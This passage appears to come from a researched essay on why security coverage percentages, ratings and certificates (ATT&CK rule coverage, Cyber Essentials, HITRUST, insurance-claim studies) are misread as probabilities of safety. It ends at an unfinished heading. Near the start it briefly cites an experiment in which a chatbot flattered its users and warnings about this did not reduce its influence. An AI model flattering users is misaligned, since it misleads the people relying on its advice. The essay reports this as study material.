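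The same scepticism exists in AI. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five developers of AI safety tests. Those in industry based their own safety decisions on simulated attacks, user logs and user feedback rather than published tests. One worried that published tests could give model makers "a false sense" of safety. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports interviews about labels for AI systems. Most comments on trust were positive, but one interviewee doubted whether anyone could rely on a label about "such a specific thing".

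The misreading is probably rare among people who build or test these systems, who can discount a score because they have better evidence, such as the results of their own attacks. A director or a customer may have only the score. Security software companies also have a reason to leave the mistake uncorrected, because some use ATT&CK in their advertising. Virkud and colleagues found at least 19 that did.

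Discounting the score helps only if the reader knows how much to discount. Someone who sees 90% coverage and cautiously assumes an 80% chance of a safe year is still using the score as a rough probability. The two invented systems compared earlier both had 90% coverage, but their chances of a year without an incident were 83% and 0.1%. The cautious reader would be about right for the first and badly wrong for the second. A reader who uses the score only to check which controls are missing avoids this problem.

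### Reports that are harder to misread

The strongest experimental evidence for a remedy comes from the second experiment by Sutherland and colleagues, with 1,273 people. Those who saw levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 got an average of 7.6 out of 18 comparisons right, while those who saw the same levels numbered 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 got 10.4. The researchers had told both groups that each level was five times as large as the one before, so the explanation alone was not enough. Changing the shape of the cells or the position of the key made much less difference. Even with the best combination of changes, people got only about 11 of the 18 right.

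That remedy depends on printing the real quantity, which an organisation that has never estimated its chance of a leak cannot do. Its easiest option is to add a warning that the score is not a probability. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that a warning would be enough. In an experiment with 2,610 people, some participants were warned that a chatbot tended to flatter its users. They trusted the chatbot slightly less than people who saw no warning, but were about as likely to be swayed by its advice. A footnote under a coverage score could similarly lower readers' opinion of the score without changing their decision.

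Publishers of scores can at least keep the date and scope attached. *AILuminate* (2025) describes how MLCommons, an industry consortium, does this for its AI safety test. A company that publishes a result must give the version of the test and declare results from retired versions obsolete. If the company changes the model's standing instructions, it must present the model as untested. MLCommons can ban companies that break the rules. But it lists as a possible weakness that it had not adopted another safeguard, a prominent statement that the test covers only a small part of what users might ask.

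Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, make detailed proposals for executives who must decide whether to release an AI model. They would replace the single verdict with a diagram that separately rates

- the quality of the evidence;
- the quality of the argument;
- how far outside experts agree;
- the numerical confidence in the claim, if anyone can estimate it.

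In their example, the last rating is low, which they expect would lead an executive to ask questions. A signed statement from the evaluator could accompany the diagram, listing the doubts the evaluator explored and the evidence that would prove the claim wrong. The report would also define "unacceptable risk" with figures, such as a specific probability of losing more than a specific sum.

Barrett and colleagues recommend giving the chance that harm will happen instead of the chance that it won't, because the positive version may encourage people to take risks. Rewording a coverage score in the same way, from "92% of controls in place" to "8% missing", makes it sound less reassuring, but a reader could just as easily mistake the 8% for the chance of a leak. Barrett and colleagues also suggest showing risk as a curve over possible losses, though they admit their own analysis could not produce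 one.

A report for the insurer might read: "In March we checked version 4 against 28 listed controls. Three did not apply, 23 were in place and two were missing: the limit on folder access and the log of file transfers. Testers attacked nine of the 23, and all nine held. We have not tested version 5 or estimated the chance of a leak."

Barrett and colleagues have not tested their formats on executives. They recommend randomised trials with different groups of readers, and would keep the designers out of the feedback rounds to avoid bias. In a trial of the insurer's report, researchers could ask directors to estimate the chance of a leak in the coming year. The best format would be the one that led the most directors to say they couldn't tell.

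## Coverage of attack lists compared with real detection

To examine the coverage figures that some buyers interpret as "90% secure", Virkud and colleagues read the detection rules of three commercial security products and compared them with ATT&CK, a catalogue that MITRE compiles from reports of real attacks. ATT&CK is organised by level of detail. A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as avoiding detection. A technique is a general way of reaching that goal, such as deleting the traces of an intrusion. A procedure is what a particular group did, down to the tools and commands. The version in the study had 14 tactics and 191 techniques.

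Detection rules detect specific procedures. One rule for the product Carbon Black searches a computer's activity for the Windows program wevtutil running with a command that clears logs, and ignores two common legitimate uses. The rule is tagged with the technique "Indicator Removal", so that technique counts as covered, even though an attacker who deleted the logs with a different program would not trigger the rule.

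### The rules behind the ticks

Virkud and colleagues copied the rules in October 2022. They analysed the three commercial sets and Sigma, a public collection with hundreds of contributors.

| Rule set | Tagged rules | Techniques with at least one rule | Coverage | Coverage by highly rated rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | 46% (severity) |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% (risk) |
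| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% (risk) |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% | 62% (criticality) |

Splunk has almost twice as many rules as Elastic but only four points more coverage, because extra rules for a technique add nothing to the score. Carbon Black has 142 rules for one technique. Each commercial product also has 19 to 25 techniques that depend on a single rule.

The last column includes only rules with high risk scores. Splunk and Elastic give each rule a risk score, which combines the damage an attack would do with the likelihood that an alert is genuine. Without the low- and medium-risk rules, their coverage falls by about half. One of Splunk's rules fires whenever someone runs curl or wget, which are everyday tools for downloading files. Splunk gives it a risk score of 1 out of 100, yet it counts as much towards coverage as any other rule. Such a rule may help in combination with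 others, but analysts are unlikely to give its alerts priority.

Carbon Black publishes no risk scores, so its 46% is based on severity, which ignores the likelihood of a false alarm. The last column therefore can't show which product is best.

All three commercial products lacked a rule for the same 53 of the 191 techniques (27.7%). If their gaps had been unrelated, we would expect only about 21 shared gaps. One reason for the overlap is that software monitoring a company's computers cannot detect everything in the catalogue. Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions of the 53 techniques and noted why each might lack a rule, sometimes giving more than one reason. They judged that 21 of them had no effective method of detection, 13 targeted other infrastructure such as cloud servers, and 8 took place on other people's platforms. For example, an attacker who reads a company's social media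 pages leaves nothing to detect on the company's computers.

To reach 100% coverage, a vendor would therefore have to write some rules that rarely work or constantly raise false alarms, so it can be good engineering to leave some techniques uncovered.

### The same threat under different labels

Vendors also disagree about which technique a rule covers. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as hacking groups or pieces of malware, that were named in the rules of at least two of the commercial products. The products had no technique labels in common for 19 of these threats, and their labels matched completely for only one. For the hacking group FIN7, the three products used 14 different labels, none of which appeared in more than one product.

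Some disagreement is expected, because a group like FIN7 does many things and each vendor may be detecting a different one. But labels also differed between nearly identical rules. Elastic and Splunk each have a rule that fires when someone runs nslookup, a tool for looking up internet addresses, with certain options, though Splunk's includes one more option. Elastic labels the activity as a way of controlling a hijacked computer and Splunk labels it as a way of stealing data, so they get credit for different techniques from almost the same detection. A rule can also have several tags, and one of Splunk's has six, so by itself it could cover 3% of the catalogue.

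A MITRE staff member told the researchers that this variety in labeling may not be a problem and could even be a good thing. That is plausible when an experienced analyst uses the labels to make sense of an alert. But the variety doesn't help a buyer comparing two vendors' percentages, because part of the difference may come from how each vendor's staff chose their labels.

Virkud and colleagues compared rules and labels. They didn't attack any system, measure how often the rules catch real intrusions, or collect records of breaches at the vendors' customers. We therefore can't tell from their data whether the product with 55% coverage stops more intrusions than the one with 48%. A product with no rule naming a threat may still catch it with a more general rule. The researchers could also study only vendors that let outsiders see their rules, which most leading vendors don't.

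### What happens when someone attacks

MITRE runs regular tests in which it imitates the attacks of known groups and records what each product detects. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, compared these records with vendors' advertising. One vendor, CrowdStrike, claimed 100% detection coverage across all 20 steps of one test. Of the 174 substeps in those steps, its product missed 22, recorded 88 without raising an alarm, and raised an alarm on the other 64 (37% of the total). CrowdStrike must have counted a step as detected even when its product had missed part of it. Shen and colleagues report similar results for other vendors.

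The 37% is also an unfair measure of the product. Investigators can use a recorded substep later, and one alarm may be enough to expose an attack. Some substeps also matter much more than others, but a plain count gives them equal weight. In another of MITRE's simulated attacks, a Windows program loaded a malicious file that carried out the later stages. A product that missed this would struggle to connect those stages with the original break-in. Missing a different malicious file, which Microsoft Word loaded, would have made little difference.

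*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026), from MITRE's own research centre, proposes measuring coverage by counting a technique's implementations, meaning the different ways to carry it out. For example, an attacker can schedule a task on Windows by using PowerShell, editing a system database called the Registry, or running the schtasks command, among other ways. If a company's rules can detect two of a technique's eight known implementations, its coverage of that technique is 2/8, whereas the usual chart would show a green box. If attackers used all eight equally often, even perfect rules for those two would catch only a quarter of their attempts.

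Feffer's method also scores how hard a rule is to evade and how well it separates attacks from normal activity. A rule that looks for a particular filename scores poorly on evasion because an attacker can rename the file. The new count gives a buyer much more information than a green box does. But software calculates the count from the rules without running an attack, and the list of implementations comes from known examples.

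### The 98.5% figure for Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a UK government scheme that certifies organisations for having five basic controls: firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection and up-to-date security patches. Suppliers need the certificate for some government contracts. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) tested the controls on paper against a list of vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit.

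They drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from the 10,488 in a public database for the two years before 2015. They then reviewed the networks of four small and medium-sized firms, including a web developer and a hotel business, and found that 137 of the 200 applied to at least one firm. Two researchers independently judged whether the five controls would deal with each vulnerability. They concluded that the controls would fully mitigate 95 of the 137 (69.3%), partly mitigate 40 (29.2%) and do nothing about 2 (1.5%).

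The first two groups add up to 98.5%. But the firm would remain exposed to 38 of the 40 partly mitigated vulnerabilities until the software or hardware vendor released a patch.

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, explain why the controls are not 98.5% effective against real attacks. The calculation assumes that firms install patches promptly, which they often fail to do. It also draws vulnerabilities at random, whereas attackers choose the ones that give them the most for their effort. Attackers only ever exploit about 5% of vulnerabilities, which would be about seven of the 137. The calculation would give 98.5% whether all seven were among the 95 that the controls fully mitigate or among the other 42.

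The four firms were real businesses, although Woods and Seymour call them hypothetical. Such and colleagues say openly that they assumed each firm had all five controls working almost perfectly, and that they left out phishing, malicious insiders and targeted attacks.

Two later sources left out these qualifications. A UK government evaluation of the scheme cited a 2015 report of the same research as evidence that the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities originating from the internet, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified* repeated the 99%. Neither sentence mentions that the controls only partly mitigated nearly a third of the vulnerabilities. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) says the 2015 report found that the controls mitigated 131 of the 200 sampled vulnerabilities, or 66%. A reader could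 therefore see the result of the same research given as 66%, 69%, 98.5% or 99%.

### Code coverage and the faults that tests catch

Software engineers have more direct evidence about coverage, because they can plant faults in a program and count how many its tests catch. Code coverage is the share of a program's lines, or other units such as branches, that the tests run. A test can't catch a fault in a line it never runs, so low coverage reveals a gap. But a test can run a faulty line and still pass, for example if it checks only that the program doesn't crash.

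A planted fault is usually a small change, such as removing one instruction, and researchers call the altered program a mutant. Two papers at the same conference in 2014 used mutants to test coverage and seemed to contradict each other. In *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) examined hundreds of open-source Java projects and found that the simplest coverage measure, the share of statements that the tests run, best predicted the share of mutants caught.

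*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) compared sets of tests within each program instead. Inozemtseva and Holmes took five large Java programs and made 31,000 sets by drawing at random from the developers' own tests, in fixed sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests. Across sets of all sizes, those that ran more statements caught many more mutants, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.95. But larger sets run more code and also catch more faults, whether or not coverage itself matters. Among sets of the same size, the correlation was always weaker and typically low to moderate. For Joda Time, a date library, it fell to about zero.

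They also calculated the share of mutants that each set of tests caught in the code it ran. In the database program HSQLDB, sets with higher coverage tended to catch a smaller share (a correlation of −0.35), because they included tests that ran a lot of code but caught few of the mutants in it. Stricter kinds of coverage did not predict detection any better, although one of them closely resembles the kind that US aviation standards require for the most critical flight software.

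Holmes and Gopinath, who had each co-written one of the two opposing papers, later helped write a joint reply, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argues that comparing test sets of equal size is misleading. Developers don't set out to write a certain number of tests, but they may add one because some code lacks a test. When they do, the extra tests are part of how aiming for coverage improves detection, so holding the size of the set fixed hides some of the benefit.

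Chen and colleagues then ran their own comparison on 231 real faults. Tests chosen to increase coverage were more likely to catch a fault than the same number of tests chosen at random, so coverage is a useful guide to which test to add next. But when the researchers took sets of tests that caught a fault and cut them down while keeping the same coverage, the smaller sets were substantially less likely to catch it. Sets cut down so that they still caught the same mutants mostly kept their ability to catch the real fault.

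The best strategy in the study was to choose tests for coverage until there was nothing left to cover, then choose tests that caught more mutants. An organisation could similarly use a checklist to find missing controls, then attack the controls it has.

All these correlations concern ranking, so even a correlation of 0.95 wouldn't mean that tests with 90% coverage catch 90% of faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes reviewed twelve earlier studies and report that most found a highly non-linear relationship between coverage and faults caught. In one, raising coverage didn't increase the number of faults caught until coverage reached 80%, and increased it only slightly after that.

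### Two assumptions in the percentage

We can work out the share of attackers' attempts that a product detects in the same way as expected incidents, going technique by technique instead of route by route:

share of attempts detected = sum over all techniques of (share of attempts that use the technique × share of those attempts that the rules detect)

This formula gives the coverage score if attackers use only the listed techniques, each equally often, and the rules catch every attempt that uses a covered technique. The same is true of code coverage, with lines of code in place of techniques and faults in place of attempts.

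The assumption about the rules is that covering a category means detecting every instance of it. Feffer's 2/8 and the faults that tests missed with unchanged coverage both show how wrong that can be. The assumption about attackers is that they will use only the techniques on the list. MITRE's staff told Virkud and colleagues that the most common misconception they meet is that ATT&CK contains every technique. It includes only behaviour that MITRE has repeatedly verified, so it may lack new methods. Similarly, a program that lacks an essential security check can still have 100% code coverage, because no test can run a line that the programmer forgot to write.

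Giving more weight to the techniques that matter most can greatly change a score. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) identified 42 techniques as top priorities for healthcare organisations and found Sigma rules for 12 of them, or 29%. In 2022, Sigma rules covered 79% of the whole ATT&CK catalogue. The 29% figure would be more informative for a hospital, although the two aren't directly comparable because the healthcare study used a later version of ATT&CK.

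Weighting techniques with data from the attack catalogue itself may add little to a simple count of techniques covered. *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques* (2022) calculates the "mitigated risk" of each control by weighting techniques according to how they occur alongside attackers' other tactics in ATT&CK. Despite its name, the measure uses no record of whether an attack succeeded. Its eight highest-ranked controls are also the eight that cover the most techniques.

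A coverage score can make a product look better or worse than it is. Suppose a product covers half the techniques in a catalogue. If attackers use the covered techniques in 95% of their attempts and the product's rules catch 80% of those, it detects 76% of all attempts. If attackers use them in 30% of attempts and the rules catch 25% of those, it detects 7.5%. Testers can estimate how much the rules catch by trying many versions of each technique. They need records of attacks on real organisations to find out how often attackers use each one.

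## Control adoption, ratings and certificates compared with recorded incidents

Insurers hold some of the best records of attacks on real organisations, because customers must report their losses to be compensated. In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Woods and Seymour collected 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from universities, that compare security controls with insurance claims or other signs of harm. They included only studies of real systems facing real attackers that measured an outcome important to the whole organisation, which excluded laboratory tests of whether an antivirus program recognises a particular virus.

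The 18 studies yielded 128 variables, each with a coefficient linking it to an outcome. Woods and Seymour could not put them all on one scale because the studies defined controls and harms differently. Some counted insurance claims, and others counted infected devices, which a security team may clean up before the company loses anything. So Woods and Seymour looked for controls that ranked near the top in study after study. The most consistent was reducing the attack surface, which means removing or locking down the systems and connections attackers can reach. Patching quickly came second.

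Companies implement controls to different degrees, which a yes-or-no checklist doesn't capture. Woods and Seymour infer from the pattern across the studies that how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. Virtual private networks (VPNs), which let staff connect to a company's systems from elsewhere, are one example. Companies with exposed devices from the VPN supplier Fortinet were three times as likely to make an insurance claim, and companies running software from another supplier, PulseSecure, were 2.6 times as likely to suffer a ransomware attack. A checklist that records only whether a company has a VPN would score these companies the same as any other company with one.

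In one study in the review, Gandal and colleagues surveyed firms in Israel about six easy controls, including a strong password policy and encryption, and about the cyberattacks they had suffered in the past year. Firms with all six controls would score 100% on a checklist of them, but 42% of these firms reported an attack, compared with 80% of firms without the six controls.

### Size as a measure of exposure

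In a 2017 study of companies that host websites, the number of internet addresses and domains each company managed explained 71% of the variance in abuse, such as phishing sites on its servers. Tens of security indicators added to the model explained only another 3%.

A large web host can have more incidents than a small one even if its abuse rate is lower. Suppose one host has 1,000 websites and criminals abuse 2% of them in a year, while another has 100,000 websites and criminals abuse 0.5%. The second host's rate is a quarter of the first's, but it has 500 abused sites and the first has 20. Someone predicting the number of incidents should therefore look at size first, although the rate per site matters more to someone choosing where to put a single website.

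The 3% result shows how much a coverage score can miss by leaving out exposure. Similarly, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that a company's revenue was the most important predictor of whether it would make an insurance claim. But the 3% doesn't show that security is nearly useless. The indicators may have measured security poorly, and if larger hosts also have better or worse security, some of the effect of security will appear as an effect of size in a model that already includes size.

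### Multi-factor authentication at 99% and at 31%

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, as well as a password. A study of Microsoft accounts found that MFA cut the risk of compromise by 99%. The insurance broker Marsh compared customers' answers about eleven controls with their insurance claims and found that MFA was the control least closely linked to claims.

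Marsh divided the probability of a claim among companies that answered "no" to a question by the probability among those that answered "yes". A ratio of 2 would mean that companies without the control were twice as likely to claim. Woods and Seymour report these and other ratios, each of which converts into a percentage difference.

| Control | Marsh's ratio | Lower probability of a claim with the control |
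|---|---|---|
| Hardening (locking down settings and features) | 5.58 | 82% |
| Limits on administrators' access | 2.92 | 66% |
| Monitoring of computers and other devices | 2.23 | 55% |
| Staff training | 1.76 | 43% |
| E-mail filtering | 1.56 | 36% |
| MFA | 1.44 | 31% |

The studies measured different harms, so 99% and 31% could both be right. Suppose that without MFA, 31% of companies' claims would begin with an account takeover. If MFA stops 99% of takeovers, it would prevent about 31% of all claims.

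Woods and Seymour suggest other explanations. One company may answer "yes" when it requires MFA only from administrators and never makes them log in again, while another that answers "yes" requires it from every employee daily. Attackers also look for accounts that a company left without MFA. Marsh's customers may also be large organisations that face more capable attackers. In a study of Google accounts, MFA tied to a device prevented 94% of attacks that began with phishing but only 76% of targeted attacks.

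Marsh also tested each control separately without adjusting for the others, even though companies with one good control tend to have several. In another study, 69% of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA doesn't help anyone restore stolen or locked files, so companies with MFA probably paid less often because they were better prepared in general.

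These overlaps make it dangerous to derive a probability from a checklist. Multiplying the six ratios in the table suggests that a company with all six controls is 144 times less likely to make a claim than a company with none. That figure would be valid only if each ratio measured the effect of its own control and the effects combined independently. If the same well-run companies have most of the controls, multiplying the ratios counts the effect of their general competence six times.

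The bias can also make good controls look harmful if a comparison ignores how often firms are targeted. Financial firms invest heavily in the best controls and still suffer many attacks, because criminals target them more.

### Ratings that predict insurance claims

BitSight and SecurityScorecard scan other companies' internet-facing systems and sell the results as security ratings, much as credit agencies rate borrowers. These ratings help predict future losses. When BitSight and Marsh compared ratings with insurance claims from November 2018 to June 2021, BitSight's overall score was the strongest predictor of a claim, and speed of patching came second. SecurityScorecard and Marsh used different scans and also found that patching was the second-best predictor.

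Combining many indicators seems to help. Woods and Seymour note that individual network settings predict little, while scores that aggregate them explain much more. This is evidence for scores based on scans, which record what is running on a company's servers regardless of what the company reports. However, scans cover only what faces the internet. A questionnaire can cover everything, but the answers may be wrong.

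A score can rank companies well by risk without giving a director the probability of a claim, and most of the insurers' published results are only relative. For instance, Coalition found that customers with one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim. That would raise a 1% chance to 1.33% and a 30% chance to about 40%.

Another insurer, At-Bay, published the share of companies that made claims, which was 0.19% for those running their own Microsoft Exchange e-mail server, 0.14% for those using Microsoft's cloud service and 0.07% for those using Google's. Companies running their own Exchange server were nearly three times as likely to claim as those using Google's service, but fewer than one in 500 of them did. Fewer claims do not necessarily mean smaller losses. IBM found that data breaches cost more at companies that had moved to the cloud.

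An insurer can use these correlations to set prices without knowing what causes them, but a director deciding where to spend money needs to know the cause. Slow patching may lead to breaches, or it may be a symptom of an understaffed IT department that also neglects other things, in which case faster patching alone would achieve less than the correlation implies. None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial, but Woods and Seymour still think the evidence on patching is a reliable guide because it agrees with the technical knowledge that an unpatched flaw gives attackers a way in.

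Woods and Seymour are more cautious about who produced the evidence. Microsoft and Google studied their own MFA, and BitSight and SecurityScorecard helped to test their own ratings. None of the industry studies went through academic peer review. Woods and Seymour are reassured that the best-supported measures are routine tasks that an IT team can do with free public advice, and that few companies profit from recommending them.

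The probability that corresponds to a given rating can also change over time. Woods and Seymour gathered their industry sources in 2023, and the BitSight comparison ends in June 2021. In April 2026, HITRUST (2026), a US organisation that certifies companies' information security, reported that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in attacks. If so, a company that takes 30 days to patch a flaw is at greater risk now than it would have been in 2021. Slow patchers may still rank below fast ones, but the old claim frequencies would be too low for both.

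### Two ratings for 23 agencies

US government inspectors judge each federal agency on the five maturity levels described earlier, then rate its whole security programme "effective" or "not effective", which is a coarser summary than any insurer uses. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), from the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed the ratings of 23 civilian agencies. Inspectors rated seven of them effective in fiscal 2020, and the share had stayed between 22% and 30% since 2017.

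Agencies assessed themselves more favorably, and most of the 23 reported that they had met their goals for detecting and preventing intrusions. Officials at all 24 agencies GAO interviewed, including the Department of Defense, believed the evaluation process had made their security more effective, and those at 14 agencies believed it had done so to a great extent.

GAO objected that a scale with only two ratings can't distinguish an agency that narrowly misses the standard from one with serious gaps. It also found that inspectors applied unclear guidance differently, so similar agencies could receive different ratings. It asked the White House budget office to clarify the guidance and adopt a more precise scale.

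The budget office at first rejected both recommendations, partly because it wanted inspectors to have flexibility. It later accepted the one about guidance. GAO closed that recommendation after new instructions in 2025 encouraged inspectors to judge each agency against its own risk tolerance and the threats it faces. GAO expects this change to make ratings more consistent, but it could also make them harder to compare, since an agency that tolerates more risk could be rated "effective" with weaker security. The recommendation for a finer scale was still open in August 2026, and the budget office had told GAO it did not plan to act on it.

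GAO wants Congress to understand agencies' relative risks, and a finer scale would help with that. Attaching a probability to each level would require records of incidents at agencies on that level. With two ratings, the records could support at most two probabilities, one for each group, and even those would be rough. If each agency rated effective had a 10% chance of a major incident each year, seven of them would average fewer than one a year between them. Agencies with better monitoring also notice more of their incidents, so the safer group might report more for a while.

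### The 99.62% figure for certified environments

HITRUST's *2026 Trust Report* (2026) gives a figure that looks much more like a probability of safety. In 2025, 99.62% of HITRUST-certified environments did not report a breach. An environment is the part of an organisation that a certificate covers, such as one software platform.

Unlike a coverage score, this percentage counts outcomes. It specifies a harm, a kind of system and a period, so a hospital choosing a supplier could reasonably take 0.38% as a first estimate of the chance that a certified environment will report a breach within a year. HITRUST uses the figure to show that certification works, but it is less useful for that purpose. In its report, HITRUST compares the 99.62% with surveys by the UK government, the consultancy KPMG, the polling company Talker Research and the reinsurer Munich Re, in which 40% or more of organisations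 had suffered a breach, and suggests that such assurance "materially reduces the likelihood of a breach". As HITRUST describes them, the surveys measured different things.

| Figures from | Unit | What counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HITRUST | Certified environment | Breach of that environment, if known to HITRUST | 2025 | 0.38% |
| UK government | Business | Breach or attack | Previous 12 months | 43% |
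| KPMG | Company with revenue above $1 billion | Cyberattack that led to a breach | "Recent" | 40% |
| Talker Research | Company | Data breach | Not given | 43% |
| Munich Re | Company | "Affected" by a breach | Not given | 47% |

Measuring breaches per company rather than per environment can by itself produce a large gap. Suppose a company runs 100 separate environments, each with a 0.38% chance of a breach in a year. If breaches are independent, the company has a 32% chance of at least one that year. A breach in a part of the company that the certificate doesn't cover would also count in any of the surveys but not in HITRUST's figure.

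The UK figure includes attacks, whether or not they succeeded. Two of the other surveys have no stated period, so some respondents may have reported a breach from many years ago. If 40% of companies suffered at least one breach over ten years, and each year carried the same independent risk, the chance in any one year would be about 5%.

HITRUST reports that 0.56% of certified environments had a breach "over the prior four years", but that figure equals the average of the four yearly rates. If each year's rate applied independently, an environment certified throughout would have had about a 2.2% chance of at least one breach over the four years.

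The yearly breach-free rate rose from 99.36% in 2022 and 2023 to 99.41% in 2024 and 99.62% in 2025. Whether chance could explain the rise depends on the number of environments. If there were 1,000 each year, breaches would have fallen from about six in 2024 to four in 2025, which could easily be chance. A fall from 590 to 380 among 100,000 environments would be hard to explain by chance.

HITRUST learns of breaches from customers, whose contracts require them to report breaches, from public sources it monitors, and from outside assessors, who ask about breaches one year into its most demanding certificate, r2. The assessors' check covers about two-thirds of active certificates. None of these methods will find a breach that the customer hasn't noticed, and HITRUST cites an average of 279 days to identify a breach in healthcare.

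Even a perfect count of incidents would not rule out selection effects. Companies choose to seek a certificate, pay for it and receive it only if they pass. They probably had better security than average before they applied, just as ransomware victims with MFA were better prepared in other ways. HITRUST could learn more by comparing companies that barely passed with companies that barely failed, since the two groups should be similar in most respects except the certificate. It can identify both groups because it scores every assessment centrally, but it would have to follow the companies that failed for a year as closely as it follows its customers.

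A company can be certified without meeting every requirement. Under r2, a company passes if it scores at least 62 in every domain. In 65% of r2 assessments in 2025, the company had at least one weakness to correct, compared with 28% for e1, the entry-level certificate. The r2 has an average of 387 requirements and the e1 has 43, so r2 assessors have far more opportunities to find something wrong.

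In 2025 the average score was above 99 for e1 and about 74 for r2, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. Assessors for e1 score only whether a company has implemented each requirement, out of 100. An r2 company usually earns at most 75 points, for its policies, procedures and implementation, because the remaining 25 come from two optional levels. A customer comparing only the numbers might prefer a supplier with 99 on e1 to one with 74 on r2, even though the second has earned nearly all the points usually available on a harder test.

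### Fifty large breaches and none in a certified environment

HITRUST also examined the 50 largest of the 710 health data breaches that a US government portal listed in 2025, and found that none of the 50 happened in an environment it had certified.

Even if certification made no difference, all 50 very large breaches could have happened outside certified environments by chance. How likely that is depends on the share of such breaches we would expect inside those environments. If the share were 5%, each breach would have a 95% chance of happening elsewhere, and if breaches are independent, the chance that all 50 would is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the share were 1%, the chance would be 61%. If it were 10%, the chance would be only 0.5%, and the finding would be hard to attribute to luck.

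HITRUST states that 24.5% of its certificates belong to healthcare organisations, but this figure doesn't show what proportion of healthcare is certified. Counting hospitals wouldn't be enough either, because a breach can reach the top 50 only if it exposes an enormous number of records. The relevant measure is the share of such large collections of records held in certified environments.

All 710 breaches would make a better test than the top 50. If we expected 5% of them to occur in certified environments, that would be about 35 breaches. A count of only five would be very unlikely to occur by chance, although it could still reflect the kind of company that seeks a certificate.

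### Coverage of AI attack techniques

In its April 2026 announcement, HITRUST also claimed that its AI Security Certification covered over 97% of the AI attack techniques it observed in the first quarter of the year. The certification adds as many as 44 requirements for organisations that use AI systems. To check its coverage, HITRUST reviewed 259 breaches, 4,761 articles about threats and almost 400,000 indicators from ATT&CK and from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI.

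That is a serious effort to keep a list current, but like other coverage figures, the 97% doesn't show how often attacks fail. HITRUST's older certificates have similar coverage figures despite very different numbers of requirements. According to the *2026 Trust Report*, the 43 requirements of e1 cover 97.3% of the ATT&CK techniques that can be mitigated, and r2 covers 100%. If coverage measured protection, the other 344 or so requirements in an average r2 assessment would add only 2.7 percentage points. HITRUST evidently thinks they add more, since it describes r2 as its highest level of assurance.

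Broad requirements make high coverage easy to reach. HITRUST says that one e1 requirement, to review all user accounts and their privileges at least once a year, addresses 30.6% of the techniques. The same requirement produced the most orders for corrective action in 2025, so this coverage comes from a control that companies often fail to carry out fully.

The web page with the AI announcement ends with an advertisement for the 99.62% breach-free rate, under the heading "The Only Certification Proven to Work". A reader could easily connect that rate with the AI announcement, but the rate pools all of HITRUST's certificates, so it can't show how well the AI requirements work.

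### Controls that may exist only on paper

A score can be wrong because its inputs are false. In March 2026, a dispute began over whether this had happened to hundreds of companies. Delve, a US startup, sells software that helps companies prepare for security audits. Many of its customers want a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on their controls, or a certificate under ISO 27001, an international security standard.

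On 18 March, an anonymous account published a long article accusing Delve of producing fraudulent audit reports, according to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal* in the business magazine Inc. DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026) alleged that the company gave customers invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the conclusions that auditors then signed. It also alleged that Delve told customers they had reached "100% compliance" while skipping major requirements.

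One allegation is that Delve's software offered a company a complete list of security measures to publish on its website before the company had done any work. The article's author, whom The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) describes as a former Delve client, wrote that the list included an attack test and data recovery exercises that never took place. If that is true, the list would have shown full coverage throughout, whatever the company did.

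Delve denies faking anything. According to TechInformed, it said on 20 March that it doesn't conduct audits and that independent licensed auditors issue all final reports. In a video on 3 April, its founders called the articles "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower" and said they used fabricated claims and selected screenshots. Delve has offered customers free repeat audits and attack tests. According to Observatorio Global's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, it also removed some auditing firms from its network, and one founder admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. The startup programme Y Combinator dropped Delve from its directory. These March and April reports record accusations and responses, and neither the removal from the directory nor the founder's admission establishes fraud.

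Outsiders could check the alleged similarity of the reports more easily than the other allegations. DeepDelver examined 494 leaked SOC 2 reports and found 493 nearly identical, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Delve has said its document templates are only starting points. Some shared wording is normal in audit reports, so the important question is whether the auditors tested each company separately.

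The accounting profession has begun looking for the same pattern elsewhere. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), which doesn't mention Delve, describes new advice to accountants who review other firms' work. If a firm's SOC 2 reports have identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, the work fails professional standards. Reviewers can't detect this from one report, which may look good by itself, so the advice is to compare several, often about five, from different partners in the firm.

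Honest assessors also make errors that raise scores. HITRUST, which checks every assessment before issuing a certificate, sent 14.2% of submissions back to the assessors in 2025. Of its reviewers' queries, 16% were about requirements marked as not applicable, and 15% were about the scope of the assessment. HITRUST has a commercial interest in showing that other schemes need such checks, but errors of either kind can inflate any score based on the percentage of controls in place.

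### A breach at an AI company with certificates

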